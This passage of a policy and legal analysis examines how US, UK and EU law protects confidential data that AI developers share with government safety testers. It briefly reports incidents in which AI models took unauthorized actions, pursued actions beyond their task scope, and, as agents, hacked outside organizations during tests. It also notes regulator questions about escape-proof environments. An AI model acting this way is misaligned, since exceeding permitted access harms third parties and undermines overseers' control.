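The institutes also have secrets of their own to protect. The UK institute tested o1 on 47 hacking challenges, 32 of which were privately developed. If those leaked, a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and high scores would then mean little. Developers sometimes want an institute's records, too. In September 2026, Anthropic's review of the UK institute's transcripts from a test in which Anthropic's models took unauthorized actions was still pending, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

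### Government testing in 2026

Developers release most major models with a system card that describes how they tested the model. The cards vary in how much they cover government testing. In the card for o1, OpenAI mentioned the joint government evaluations but left out the results, so readers had to look for them in the institutes' own report.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, says that outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Its executive summary credits METR, a nonprofit evaluator, by name but does not name any government institute. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that the UK institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had tested the earlier Mythos 5. Comparable American organizations did get access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1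 from UK safety testing body*.

When the UK institute tested OpenAI's Astra, it found that the model would still pursue actions outside the scope of its task, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. In the opening summary of its system card, OpenAI says Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope. Both can be true, but someone who read only the summary would learn about the improvement and not the remaining problem.

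Later in September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said the institute would keep its early access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

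Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute already relied on the companies' goodwill. The September request suggests that it also needs Washington's goodwill.

The US center's count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 gives a sense of scale but says little about access. The total may include tests of models already on sale, and NIST did not break it down by company or by what the testers received. The detailed public evidence therefore comes from a small share of the work, and mostly from 2024 and 2025. As of early December 2026, it looks like this:

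| Data type | Sensitivity | Public evidence of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query access | Lowest; the developer can close the account | Strong: joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1; early access to ChatGPT Agent |
| Versions with reduced safeguards | Moderate; a thief could keep dangerous answers | Strong: o1, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025; "frequently", according to NIST in 2026 |
| Visible reasoning | Moderate to high; rivals could train on it | Partial: Anthropic models' full reasoning; OpenAI's monitors, but not GPT-5 in one UK test |
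| Details of safeguards | High until the developer redesigns them | Strong: both companies in 2025, confirmed by UK AISI |
| Fine-tuning access | High; a thief could build a harmful version | No well-documented case for a closed model |
| Internal safety documents | High; the developer can't recall them | Good: vulnerability records and safeguards reports from Anthropic; misuse policy from OpenAI |
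| Weights | Highest; the loss is permanent | No public case for a closed model |
| Results and transcripts | Low to very high, depending on the content and on whether a fix exists | Strong: the institutes produce them; outside agencies read the o1 transcripts |

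## How far does US law protect what a developer hands over?

US law protects developer data fairly well from members of the public who ask to see it. It protects the data much less from other parts of the government, and it offers little help after a leak. Unlike some regulators, the US center has no secrecy statute of its own, so developers rely on general laws and on court cases from other fields (food stamps, car factories and pesticides).

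### Requests from the public

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The law covers records of the US center's work with outside organizations. In *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, Feathers (2024) asked NIST for the agendas and minutes of every meeting of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that does research with NIST. NIST sent some documents in response.

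Developers rely mainly on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that an agency obtained "from a person" and that is privileged or confidential. Trade secrets are the smaller category. According to *Exemption 4*, a set of Justice Department training slides, a trade secret has to relate directly to how a company makes its product, not to how the finished product performs. A training method or a set of weights should qualify, but a benchmark score probably wouldn't, so a developer would have to defend it as confidential commercial information.

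The leading case on the word "confidential" is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps every year from 2005 to 2010, and the department refused. Under the test many courts then used, the department had to show that disclosure would probably cause "substantial competitive harm". After a trial, a judge found that the grocers might suffer some harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release the figures.

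The department chose not to appeal, but it alerted the retailers. Their trade association took over the case and won six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The majority rejected the harm test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

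The department's decision not to appeal should worry developers, because it shows that officials can lose interest in defending a company's secrets. The grocers kept their secrets only because they heard about the ruling in time to appeal.

The justices did not decide whether information loses its protection if the government never promised to keep it private, because the grocers had such a promise. Under the Justice Department's *Step-by-Step Guide*, an agency official first asks whether the company customarily keeps the information private. If it does, an express or implied promise of confidentiality is enough to protect the information. Without a promise, the information is still protected if the government did not indicate at the time that it would publish it. This would help a developer whose MOU has no secrecy clause, although judges don't have to follow the guide.

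In May 2026, NIST invited more organizations to join the consortium and told them it would not treat anything in their application letters as proprietary, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). A company that described a secret research method in its letter would have a weak claim to confidentiality.

*Argus Leader* probably changed less for AI developers than for grocers, because the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had since 1992 applied an easier test to information that companies gave the government voluntarily, as developers do with the US center. *Argus Leader* would matter more if Congress made reporting compulsory. Harm also remains relevant in a weaker form. The Justice Department tells agencies to consider whether releasing a record would foreseeably cause harm, so a requester can still argue that an old secret no longer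 needs protection.

Exemption 4 covers information obtained "from a person," and a federal agency does not count as a person, so the exemption may not cover information the agency produces itself. If the center's staff summarize a company's document, the summary keeps the document's protection, according to the Justice Department slides. But when the center's own testers attack a model and record the results, it is less clear that they obtained those results from the company. The company could argue that the answers came from its model. NIST could also try other exemptions, such as those for internal deliberations and classified information. Still, Exemption 4 protects test results and transcripts less certainly than it protects an ordinary company memo, even though a transcript may be far more dangerous.

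### Officials who disclose secrets

Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. In 1975, a Defense Department agency decided to release records about hiring at a Chrysler plant and gave the company five days' notice. Chrysler sued, and in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that FOIA is purely a disclosure law and gives companies no right to block a release.

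Chrysler had more success with the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law that grew out of an 1864 measure against disclosures by tax collectors. The current version, the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1905*, applies to federal employees who, without legal authority, disclose a company's trade secrets or its "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". They can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and they lose their jobs.

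In the Chrysler case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that this law binds an agency acting officially, rejecting the government's suggestion that it dealt only with leaks by individuals. An agency can rely on a regulation that permits disclosure only if Congress gave it the power to make such a rule and it followed the proper procedure. In practice, according to the Justice Department's slides, agencies don't release Exemption 4 material at their own discretion.

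Companies can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act. But until an agency releases their information, they can ask a judge to review the planned release under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, and argue that the release would be a crime.

Federal prosecutors enforce the Trade Secrets Act, so after a leak they would have to bring a case against another government employee. The Act's text lists federal employees and private-sector staff on one kind of formal exchange, but not ordinary contractors. An outside specialist whom the center hires to test a model may therefore owe secrecy only under a contract.

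### Seven working days to object

A company can go to court in time to stop a release only if it knows the release is coming. President Reagan's Executive Order 12600 (Reagan Library, 1987) requires agencies to warn a company before they release its confidential information under FOIA and to consider its objections. The order creates no right that a company can enforce, and a later president could revoke it.

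The Commerce Department also has a regulation on the subject, which covers NIST. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential commercial information*, as it stood in July 2026, the process works like this:

- The company marks the parts of its submission that it considers confidential. The marking expires after ten years unless the company justifies a longer period.
- If someone requests marked material and the department might release it, the department sends the company written notice. It must also do so for unmarked material that it has reason to think Exemption 4 may protect.
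- The company has seven working days to object, or ten with an extension, and must explain why each passage qualifies. If it doesn't reply, the department assumes that it has no objection.
- If the department decides to release the material anyway, it must give its reasons and wait another seven working days, or ten if it has granted an extension.

Seven working days would be very tight for defending several thousand pages of test transcripts, though it is enough for a short memo. The company also has to be careful about what it writes in its objection, which may itself be open to a FOIA request.

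The regulation covers FOIA requests and FOIA lawsuits. It does not require the center to tell a developer when it passes a document to another agency or a congressional committee.

### Compensation for a lost secret

If the government itself discloses a secret, the owner may be able to claim its value. The main case concerns Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides. It had to submit the data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell the products. Congress later allowed the agency to disclose much of the data and to use it when judging rivals' applications.

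In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trade secret recognized by state law is property, which the government may not take without just compensation. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted each set of data. Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law contained no guarantees about this kind of data, so Monsanto had no claim. From then until September 30, 1978, the law let companies designate their trade secrets and guaranteed that the Environmental Protection Agency would not disclose them, so Monsanto could have a claim for data from those years. After that, the amended law gave companies notice that their data could be disclosed, so Monsanto had no claim for data submitted from then on.

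Monsanto also cited the Trade Secrets Act, but the court said the act is "not a guarantee of confidentiality" to companies that submit data. Even for the middle period, the company could get money but not an order stopping the disclosure.

A developer should therefore get an explicit written promise before it hands over anything valuable. Another reason is that, under the opinion, a company loses its property right in a secret if it reveals it to people who have no duty to protect it. Sharing under a non-binding MOU with no secrecy terms could come close to such a disclosure, though the developer could still point to the duty that the Trade Secrets Act places on federal employees.

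NIST has a standard form for promising confidentiality, the *Non-Disclosure Agreement for Receipt of Proprietary Information*. In it, the parties describe the information and name the NIST representatives who will receive it. OpenAI and Anthropic may have signed something similar.

Compensation suits some secrets better than others. In Monsanto, the court was concerned with the data's lost market value. A rival might pay well for a training method, so a court could try to price it. A list of ways to make a model misbehave has no lawful market, and the public might bear the main losses from its release.

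### What a CRADA adds

Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, no confidential commercial information that a federal laboratory obtains from its CRADA partner "shall be disclosed". The ban has no expiry date and leaves the agency no discretion. It also looks much like the explicit guarantee that helped Monsanto.

The center's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were only MOUs, but it uses CRADAs for some of its work. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, it signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on data while keeping it private.

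A developer with only an MOU might argue that the agreement is legally a CRADA, but it would be rash to share secrets on that basis. The statutory definition covers "any agreement" in which a federal laboratory contributes staff, equipment or other resources and an outside party contributes resources toward specified research. Joint testing of a model fits that description fairly well. But a laboratory director needs the agency's permission to enter into a CRADA, and NIST chose not to call these documents CRADAs.

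The statute has a weaker rule for information that the joint research produces. If the information would have been confidential had it come from the company, the laboratory's director "may" protect it for up to five years after its development, including by exempting it from FOIA. This fills the gap left by the words "from a person" in Exemption 4, so a CRADA is particularly useful for test results and transcripts. Because the protection is optional, a developer would want the director's commitment in writing before testing starts.

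Five years of protection is long enough for most test scores, which will be of little use to a rival by then. Dangerous biological information can stay useful much longer, because a model's correct answer about growing a virus will still be correct in 2031. Since 2021 an agency has been able to extend the protection to 30 years in total, but only if the information might need that long "to reach commercialization". Congress gave nuclear technology as an example. The condition fits a reactor design much better than a jailbreak, because nobody intends to commercialize a jailbreak.

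### The consortium's contract

The closest thing to a public confidentiality contract for the center's work is the CRADA template for its consortium. When NIST (2023) invited organizations to join, it told them they would have to sign a consortium CRADA if accepted. The template shows what NIST was willing to offer partners at about the time of the 2024 MOUs, but a developer can't assume that its own MOU contains the same terms.

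Article 4 of the template makes whoever supplies confidential information responsible for marking it. A company can easily stamp a memo, but its engineers may forget to follow up after explaining a safeguard on a video call. Transcripts are even harder to mark, because a test can produce thousands of pages before anyone at the company has read them.

The recipient then promises its "best efforts" to keep marked information confidential, which is weaker than a guarantee. A company that complained about a theft would have to show that NIST hadn't tried hard enough, not just that the information got out. The clause doesn't weaken the statute, which bans disclosure regardless of NIST's efforts.

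The article also allows NIST to share the information with the Secretary of Commerce, who heads the department to which NIST belongs. A company that thinks it is sharing information only with a measurement laboratory may therefore also be informing the official who can restrict its foreign sales, as the department did to Anthropic in June 2026.

The contract also excludes liability for disclosures that the law requires, so a company has no contract claim if a judge orders NIST to release its document. The template leaves national-security testing to separate agreements. The May 2026 agreements are about that kind of testing, so the published terms probably don't govern the center's most sensitive work.

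### A memo about AI's share of the coding

Suppose a developer sends the US center a four-page memo with acceleration data. It states that AI does 60 percent of the developer's research coding. A journalist hears about the memo and files a FOIA request with NIST.

NIST can release only what it holds. If the company had let two officials read the memo at its own offices without keeping a copy, the journalist could get at most their notes. Here NIST has a copy, which the company marked as confidential. Unless NIST has already decided to withhold the memo, it notifies the company, which has seven working days to reply.

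Under an MOU, the journalist's best argument is that the 60 percent figure is not commercial information. The journalist could cite the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), which concerned reports in which federal contractors list their workers by race, ethnicity and other categories. The court held that such data is not commercial and that the Labor Department must release it, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Disclosure of EEO-1 Reports Under FOIA* (2025). The journalist could argue that if the makeup of a workforce isn't commercial, neither is the division of labor between programmers and machines.

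The company would answer that the figure concerns how it makes its product, how quickly and at what cost. The Justice Department's slides support this answer, since under them information is commercial if the company has a commercial interest in it. The trial judge in the Chrysler case even accepted that lists of job titles, with the number of people in each job, fell within Exemption 4, though the Supreme Court did not settle that point. The company would probably win, but the journalist's argument is serious, especially in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind the federal trial courts.

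The company must also show that it keeps the figure private. If its chief executive has already mentioned 60 percent in an interview, Exemption 4 no longer protects that number. NIST might then have to release the sentence containing it and black out the rest, such as a breakdown by research team. If the company has not disclosed the figure, a secrecy clause in the MOU would settle whether it is confidential. Without one, the Justice Department's guide still favors the company, but the journalist could ask a judge to decide the question that *Argus Leader* left open.

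Under an MOU, NIST would most likely withhold the memo. If NIST decided to release it, the company would get a second notice and could ask a judge to stop the release. The Trade Secrets Act would help the company, because the share of coding done by AI fits the Act's words "operations" and "style of work" quite naturally.

Under a CRADA the journalist would raise the same objections, because the CRADA statute uses Exemption 4's definition of confidential commercial information. A CRADA therefore protects the figure only if it is commercial. In that case NIST has to withhold the memo, and the same result is more certain than under an MOU because the company does not have to rely on finding a promise of secrecy in the agreement.

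The two kinds of agreement differ more if the center calculated the 60 percent figure itself, for example by studying the company's records in a joint project. Under an MOU, the company would have to argue that a government calculation is still information "from a person". It would have a decent case if the center had only summarized company records, and a weaker one if the center had run its own measurements. Under a CRADA, the director could protect the figure for up to five years either way.

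### Congress, other agencies and courts

Congress can get the memo more easily than a journalist can. FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. A member who asks without a committee's backing has no stronger claim than any other requester, but a committee with subpoena power is in a much better position.

The company could object that the Trade Secrets Act contains no exception for Congress. The next section of the U.S. Code, on bank examination reports, has exceptions for both Congress and court orders, so lawmakers knew how to write them. A committee would answer that its power to investigate is sufficient legal authority. In practice the committee has the stronger position, because NIST has little reason to fight the people who oversee its budget over a company's memo. The CRADA statute doesn't mention Congress either, and would lead to the same dispute. Once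 a committee has the memo, a member can read it aloud at a hearing, and the Constitution protects that member from being sued for it.

Another agency may be able to get a developer's data without a subpoena. Specialists from two other agencies read the o1 transcripts in 2024. In the Monsanto case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Trade Secrets Act gives companies no assurance against an agency's internal use of their data. The law is less settled on passing data from one agency to another, and an MOU might forbid it. Under a CRADA, the developer could argue that giving the memo to the Pentagon is a disclosure, which the statute bans. Government lawyers would probably reply that the ban covers only disclosure to people outside the government. The statute does not specify, so a developer that cares about this should have the permitted agencies named in the contract.

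A court could also order NIST to produce the memo, for instance in a lawsuit by shareholders who think the company exaggerated its use of AI. The shareholders would more likely demand it from the company, and no agreement with NIST could prevent that. In either case, a judge can limit access to the lawyers and their experts, as judges often do with business secrets. A NIST employee who obeyed an order to produce the memo would have a strong defense under the Trade Secrets Act, since the disclosure would be "authorized by law".

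## How do the UK and EU protections compare?

In Britain, a developer can sue the government for breaking a confidence even if the two sides never signed a contract. Otherwise, Britain, like the US, relies on general laws written for other purposes and on unpublished agreements. The EU put its confidentiality duties in the AI Act, which also lets the EU AI Office demand data that the US center and the UK institute can only ask for.

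### Requests to the UK institute

The UK institute is part of a government department, DSIT, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers its records. Anyone in the world can file a request. DSIT normally has 20 working days to answer and must release the information unless an exemption applies.

Some exemptions are absolute, so DSIT can refuse a request once it shows that the exemption applies. The others are qualified, and under section 2 of the Act, DSIT can rely on them only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

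A developer would probably rely most on section 41, an absolute exemption for information given to the government in confidence. Under *Part II Exempt information*, it applies only if DSIT obtained the information from another person and releasing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over. The public interest still matters because, as the official notes to the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* explain, judges won't enforce a confidence when the public has a strong enough reason to know. But the people who want disclosure have to supply that reason.

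The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which reviews refusals, warns in *Section 41* that labeling a document "confidential" is not enough. DSIT has to show that the company shared it in confidence. According to ICO guidance, DSIT may also refuse in some cases to say whether it holds the information. This could matter before a launch, since confirming that the institute has test results for a model would reveal to rivals that the model exists.

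Section 41 has the same gap as Exemption 4 of the American law. It does not cover information that a public authority generates itself, according to a guidance note from the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative, a nonprofit. A developer's policy manual is therefore better protected from disclosure than the institute's own report on how to get around that policy. As in America, it is unclear whether test transcripts are covered, and the institute's scores and conclusions would be even harder to bring under the exemption.

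Section 43 fills much of this gap. It covers trade secrets and any information, whoever wrote it, whose release would be likely to harm anyone's commercial interests. However, the exemption is qualified, according to *The Freedom of Information (FOI) Act*, a Northern Ireland guide for businesses. A journalist could accept that releasing a report would embarrass a developer and hurt its sales, but still argue that the public should know the model is dangerous.

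Section 24 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* applies when secrecy is "required for the purpose of safeguarding national security". Bangor University's *Exemptions* correctly lists it as a qualified exemption. Section 23, which covers information that comes from or relates to the security services, is absolute, according to Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Freedom of Information exemptions*. The Northern Ireland guide lists national security among the absolute exemptions, which is correct only for section 23. If GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, helped the institute assess a model's hacking skills, DSIT could withhold GCHQ's contribution without weighing the public interest.

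The institute can also use other qualified exemptions for its test results. Section 31 protects the prevention of crime, which suits a list of working jailbreaks. Section 22A protects unfinished research intended for publication, if early release would do harm. DSIT therefore has plenty of grounds for refusing a request, but it also decides whether to use them, which is the weak point for a developer.

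The Act gives the developer no right to a warning before a release, although an official code encourages departments to consult companies first. Only the person who made the request can complain to the ICO. A developer could still ask a court to intervene if it heard about the planned release in time. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, gives seven working days' notice.

### What requesters have obtained

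No published ICO decision appears to concern the institute's dealings with a developer. The closest, ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), involves its parent department, which released some records and withheld others when asked about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment. In December 2025 the information commissioner sided with DSIT on both disputed exemptions, section 43 and section 36, which protects the effective conduct of public affairs.

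Both exemptions are qualified, so the commissioner had to weigh the public interest, and DSIT still won. That should reassure developers a little. But the case concerned records of an investment negotiation, and there is a much greater public interest in evidence that a popular product can help someone make a weapon.

In response to another request, from a consultancy called Valliance, DSIT said it had "not undertaken any trials" under OpenAI's memorandum more than seven months after signing it, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). The answer probably concerns trials of OpenAI's technology in public services, since the institute was testing the company's models throughout this period under separate arrangements.

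The government can also refuse a request because of cost, without considering secrecy. It refused a request for its agreements with a long list of companies, including Anthropic, because answering would have exceeded the Act's cost limit. A request for one contract with one developer would be harder to refuse on that ground.

The memo in the American example states that AI does 60 percent of a developer's research coding. If the developer sent it to DSIT in confidence, section 41 would very likely protect it. The requester could argue that the public needs to know how quickly AI is taking over AI research, but under section 41 that argument would have to be strong enough to defeat a lawsuit by the developer. If the institute had worked out the 60 percent figure itself, DSIT might have to rely on section 43 instead, and the same argument would be more likely to succeed.

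### Breach of confidence and official secrets

Under the 1968 English case *Coco v A.N. Clark*, a company that sues for breach of confidence normally has to prove that the information was confidential by nature, that the recipient received it under a duty of confidence, and that the recipient used it without permission, to the owner's detriment. The duty can arise from a contract or from the circumstances in which the information was shared. For example, an engineer who explains an unreleased safeguard to a government tester in a private meeting has a good case that the tester owes a duty of confidence.

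This helps developers whose public memoranda with Britain are not legally binding. Government lawyers could argue that this disclaimer shows neither side wanted legal duties, but they would struggle to persuade a judge that a company had handed over an unreleased model with no such duties attached.

The duty of confidence also limits how officials use the data within government, because a recipient may use confidential information only for the purpose the owner shared it for. If the institute passed test transcripts to trade negotiators, the developer might be able to sue, but it would first have to find out, and a memorandum as broad as OpenAI's might have permitted the sharing.

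A UK court can award damages for a breach. In an ordinary lawsuit it generally can't issue an injunction against a government department, so it declares the department's duty and relies on the department to comply, as British governments normally do.

UK criminal law on leaks is narrower than its reputation. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, civil servants and government contractors can face up to two years in prison for disclosing certain kinds of official information. These mainly cover security and intelligence, defense, international relations, and information that helps people commit crimes or avoid getting caught. An older law covered almost anything an official learned at work, and Parliament deliberately narrowed it.

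A civil servant who leaked a developer's training method to a newspaper would therefore probably not commit an offense under the 1989 Act, unless the leak damaged defense or another protected interest. The memo about coding would probably fall outside the Act too. A leaked jailbreak is more likely to be covered, especially if someone used it to commit a crime. The American Trade Secrets Act does almost the reverse, protecting business secrets as such but not listing ordinary contractors.

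A separate law, the National Security Act 2023, covers spying. Anyone in Britain who steals or passes on a trade secret for a foreign power can face up to 14 years in prison. This is the kind of leak developers fear most. If a secret were leaked to a commercial rival with no foreign government involved, the developer's main remedies would be a lawsuit and a complaint to the leaker's employer.

### Article 78 and the EU's duty of secrecy

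Article 78 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2025, a year before the EU AI Office's enforcement powers. It binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law. They must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*. They must also:

- request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers
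- put adequate and effective cybersecurity measures in place
- delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

No published British or American agreement with a developer contains anything as specific as the deletion rule, but the rule may not force officials to delete data for many years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission five years to fine a company for a violation. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Officials could reasonably say that they still need a file while a fine remains possible. Most models would be long out of date by the time their files were deleted, though a transcript containing dangerous biological information might not be.

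Article 78 of the AI Act makes an exception to confidentiality for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Margoni and King (2026) conclude that transparency and secrecy limit each other in the Act, and that neither simply overrides the other. The protection Article 78 gives a developer's documents therefore depends partly on what they show.

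Critics disagree about whom the article favors. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that it favors companies, because regulators must meet an undefined standard of strict necessity, while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming that information is confidential. The concern about strict necessity is fair, since a developer's lawyers can dispute whether each request is necessary.

The Commission's July 2026 regulation largely answers the second part, at least once the Commission has opened proceedings. The Commission can then require a company to justify secrecy for each document or passage and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission plans to disclose something the company claims is secret, the company has one week to object. The Commission must then give its reasons and wait at least another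 week.

EU officials also have a duty of secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Even after they leave their jobs, they must not disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs. Independent experts who evaluate models for the Commission must also comply with Article 339. The Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them, and can end an appointment if an expert stops protecting confidential information.

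Neither article sets a penalty for leaks. The Commission can discipline its staff, up to dismissal and a cut in their pensions, and a company can sue the EU for damages. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Commission liable to an informant whose employer had identified him from documents that officials handed over. The Court halved his damages because his own carelessness had contributed to the harm. A developer who sued over a leak would still have to prove how much the secret was worth.

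### Public access to EU files

Regulation 1049/2001 lets any EU citizen or resident request documents that the Commission holds, including those it wrote itself. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security, defense or international relations. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

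Unlike section 41 in the UK and Exemption 4 in the US, these rules don't depend on who produced a document, so the results of a Commission evaluation get the same protection as a developer's own report. But the EU has no equivalent of section 41's absolute protection for commercial secrets. To keep the memo about coding confidential, the EU would have to overcome a public-interest argument for disclosure, regardless of who calculated the 60 percent figure.

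EU judges let the Commission presume that documents in a competition case are confidential without examining each one. The Commission will probably want the same presumption for its AI Act files, but no ruling appears to have settled whether it applies. Without it, officials would have to read each document and justify withholding it, which is a lot of work when a model evaluation produces thousands of pages.

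### What the EU AI Office can demand

Developers have to tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Most of the relevant companies have also signed the Code of Practice, a document that independent experts drew up in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, although the legal duties behind it are not. Under the Code's safety chapter, the makers of the most advanced models send the EU AI Office three main things:

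- Their safety framework, which explains how they assess and control severe risks, along with any updates.
- A report on each new model, normally by the time it goes on sale in the EU. It describes the model, the risks and test results, the safeguards, and why the company considers the release acceptable.
- Reports of serious incidents. The first is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and a theft of weights has a five-day deadline.

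The developer may black out parts of the model report only if national-security law requires it. That exception could become important if more American testing is classified, because a US company might then have findings about its own model that it can't show the EU.

The EU AI Office can go beyond the Code. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, plus any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline for each request. The US center and the UK institute don't have to provide these details, but companies can ignore their requests.

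If the documents aren't enough, or if the office is investigating an EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. The article mentions access through a programming interface and access to source code. Under the July 2026 regulation, which took effect on August 10, the Commission may also ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees.

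Officials could examine the weights on the developer's own machines, so access does not have to involve giving them a copy. The strict-necessity rule gives a developer a good argument for that arrangement.

The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This stops the company from learning the tests and preparing its next model for them. But without those logs, the developer would have trouble proving that an outside expert had misused the access, and the Commission would have to rely on its own records.

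Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to fix a problem, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Information that a developer supplies can therefore lead the Commission to order a model's withdrawal.

EU fines became possible on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing to provide information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for such refusals, but the official text sets the same maximum for all violations.

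### The inquiries of 2026

The Commission relied on persuasion until August. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported. OpenAI had been quicker to offer the Commission access to a new model. Before Anthropic agreed, a Commission spokesperson said that once the new powers started, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

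In July both companies disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside organizations during tests. They told the Commission before telling the public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. In its first regulatory move under the AI Act, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by late August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

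OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the EU AI Office documents about the incidents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape.

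Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies.

The AI Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority because they happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the exemption would protect a developer's internal research data, including evidence of AI self-acceleration, better than any secrecy rule, because the Commission couldn't demand the data.

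A formal investigation would also give more people access to the file. Once the Commission sends a company its preliminary findings, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, which may include documents from other developers. These advisers have to sign secrecy terms, may use the documents only for that case and related ones, and can't show them to their client. If they take a job with the company or one of its competitors within three years, they have to tell the Commission, but the regulation does not stop them from taking it.

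If a developer gives the Commission safety documents to help it understand a rival's mistake, the rival's advisers could get to see them. The Commission can withhold a document from the advisers only in exceptional circumstances. If the developer supplied the document voluntarily, the regulation treats the developer as having agreed to this access.

### Does compulsion make secrets safer?

As of early December 2026, the protections at the three bodies look like this:

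| | US center | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | None | None | Can demand information and model access; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Permitted use | Depends on unpublished agreements; the Trade Secrets Act does not restrict internal use | The purpose for which the developer shared the data, plus any contract terms | Assessing risk and enforcing the AI Act, including against the developer; deletion when no longer needed |
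| Onward sharing | Other agencies take part in tests; Congress can demand data | No specific statute; confidence and contract set the limits | National authorities, appointed experts, the outside advisers of a company under investigation, and foreign regulators with a secrecy arrangement |
| Public access | FOIA, with notice to the developer; the center's own results are less secure without a CRADA | Freedom of Information Act 2000; absolute protection only for data received in confidence or linked to the security services | Regulation 1049/2001; commercial secrets can yield to an overriding public interest |
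| Penalties for leaks | Up to a year in prison and loss of the job; compensation in some cases | Damages; up to two years in prison, but only for certain kinds of information | Discipline or dismissal; damages from the EU |

The EU AI Office has the most power to demand data and the most detailed duties to protect it. Compulsion may strengthen confidentiality, because companies that can't refuse a request will press lawmakers for protection, and lawmakers who want honest answers have a motive to provide it. Recital 167 of the EU AI Act, which explains the purpose of Article 78, says that confidentiality should help authorities cooperate and trust each other.

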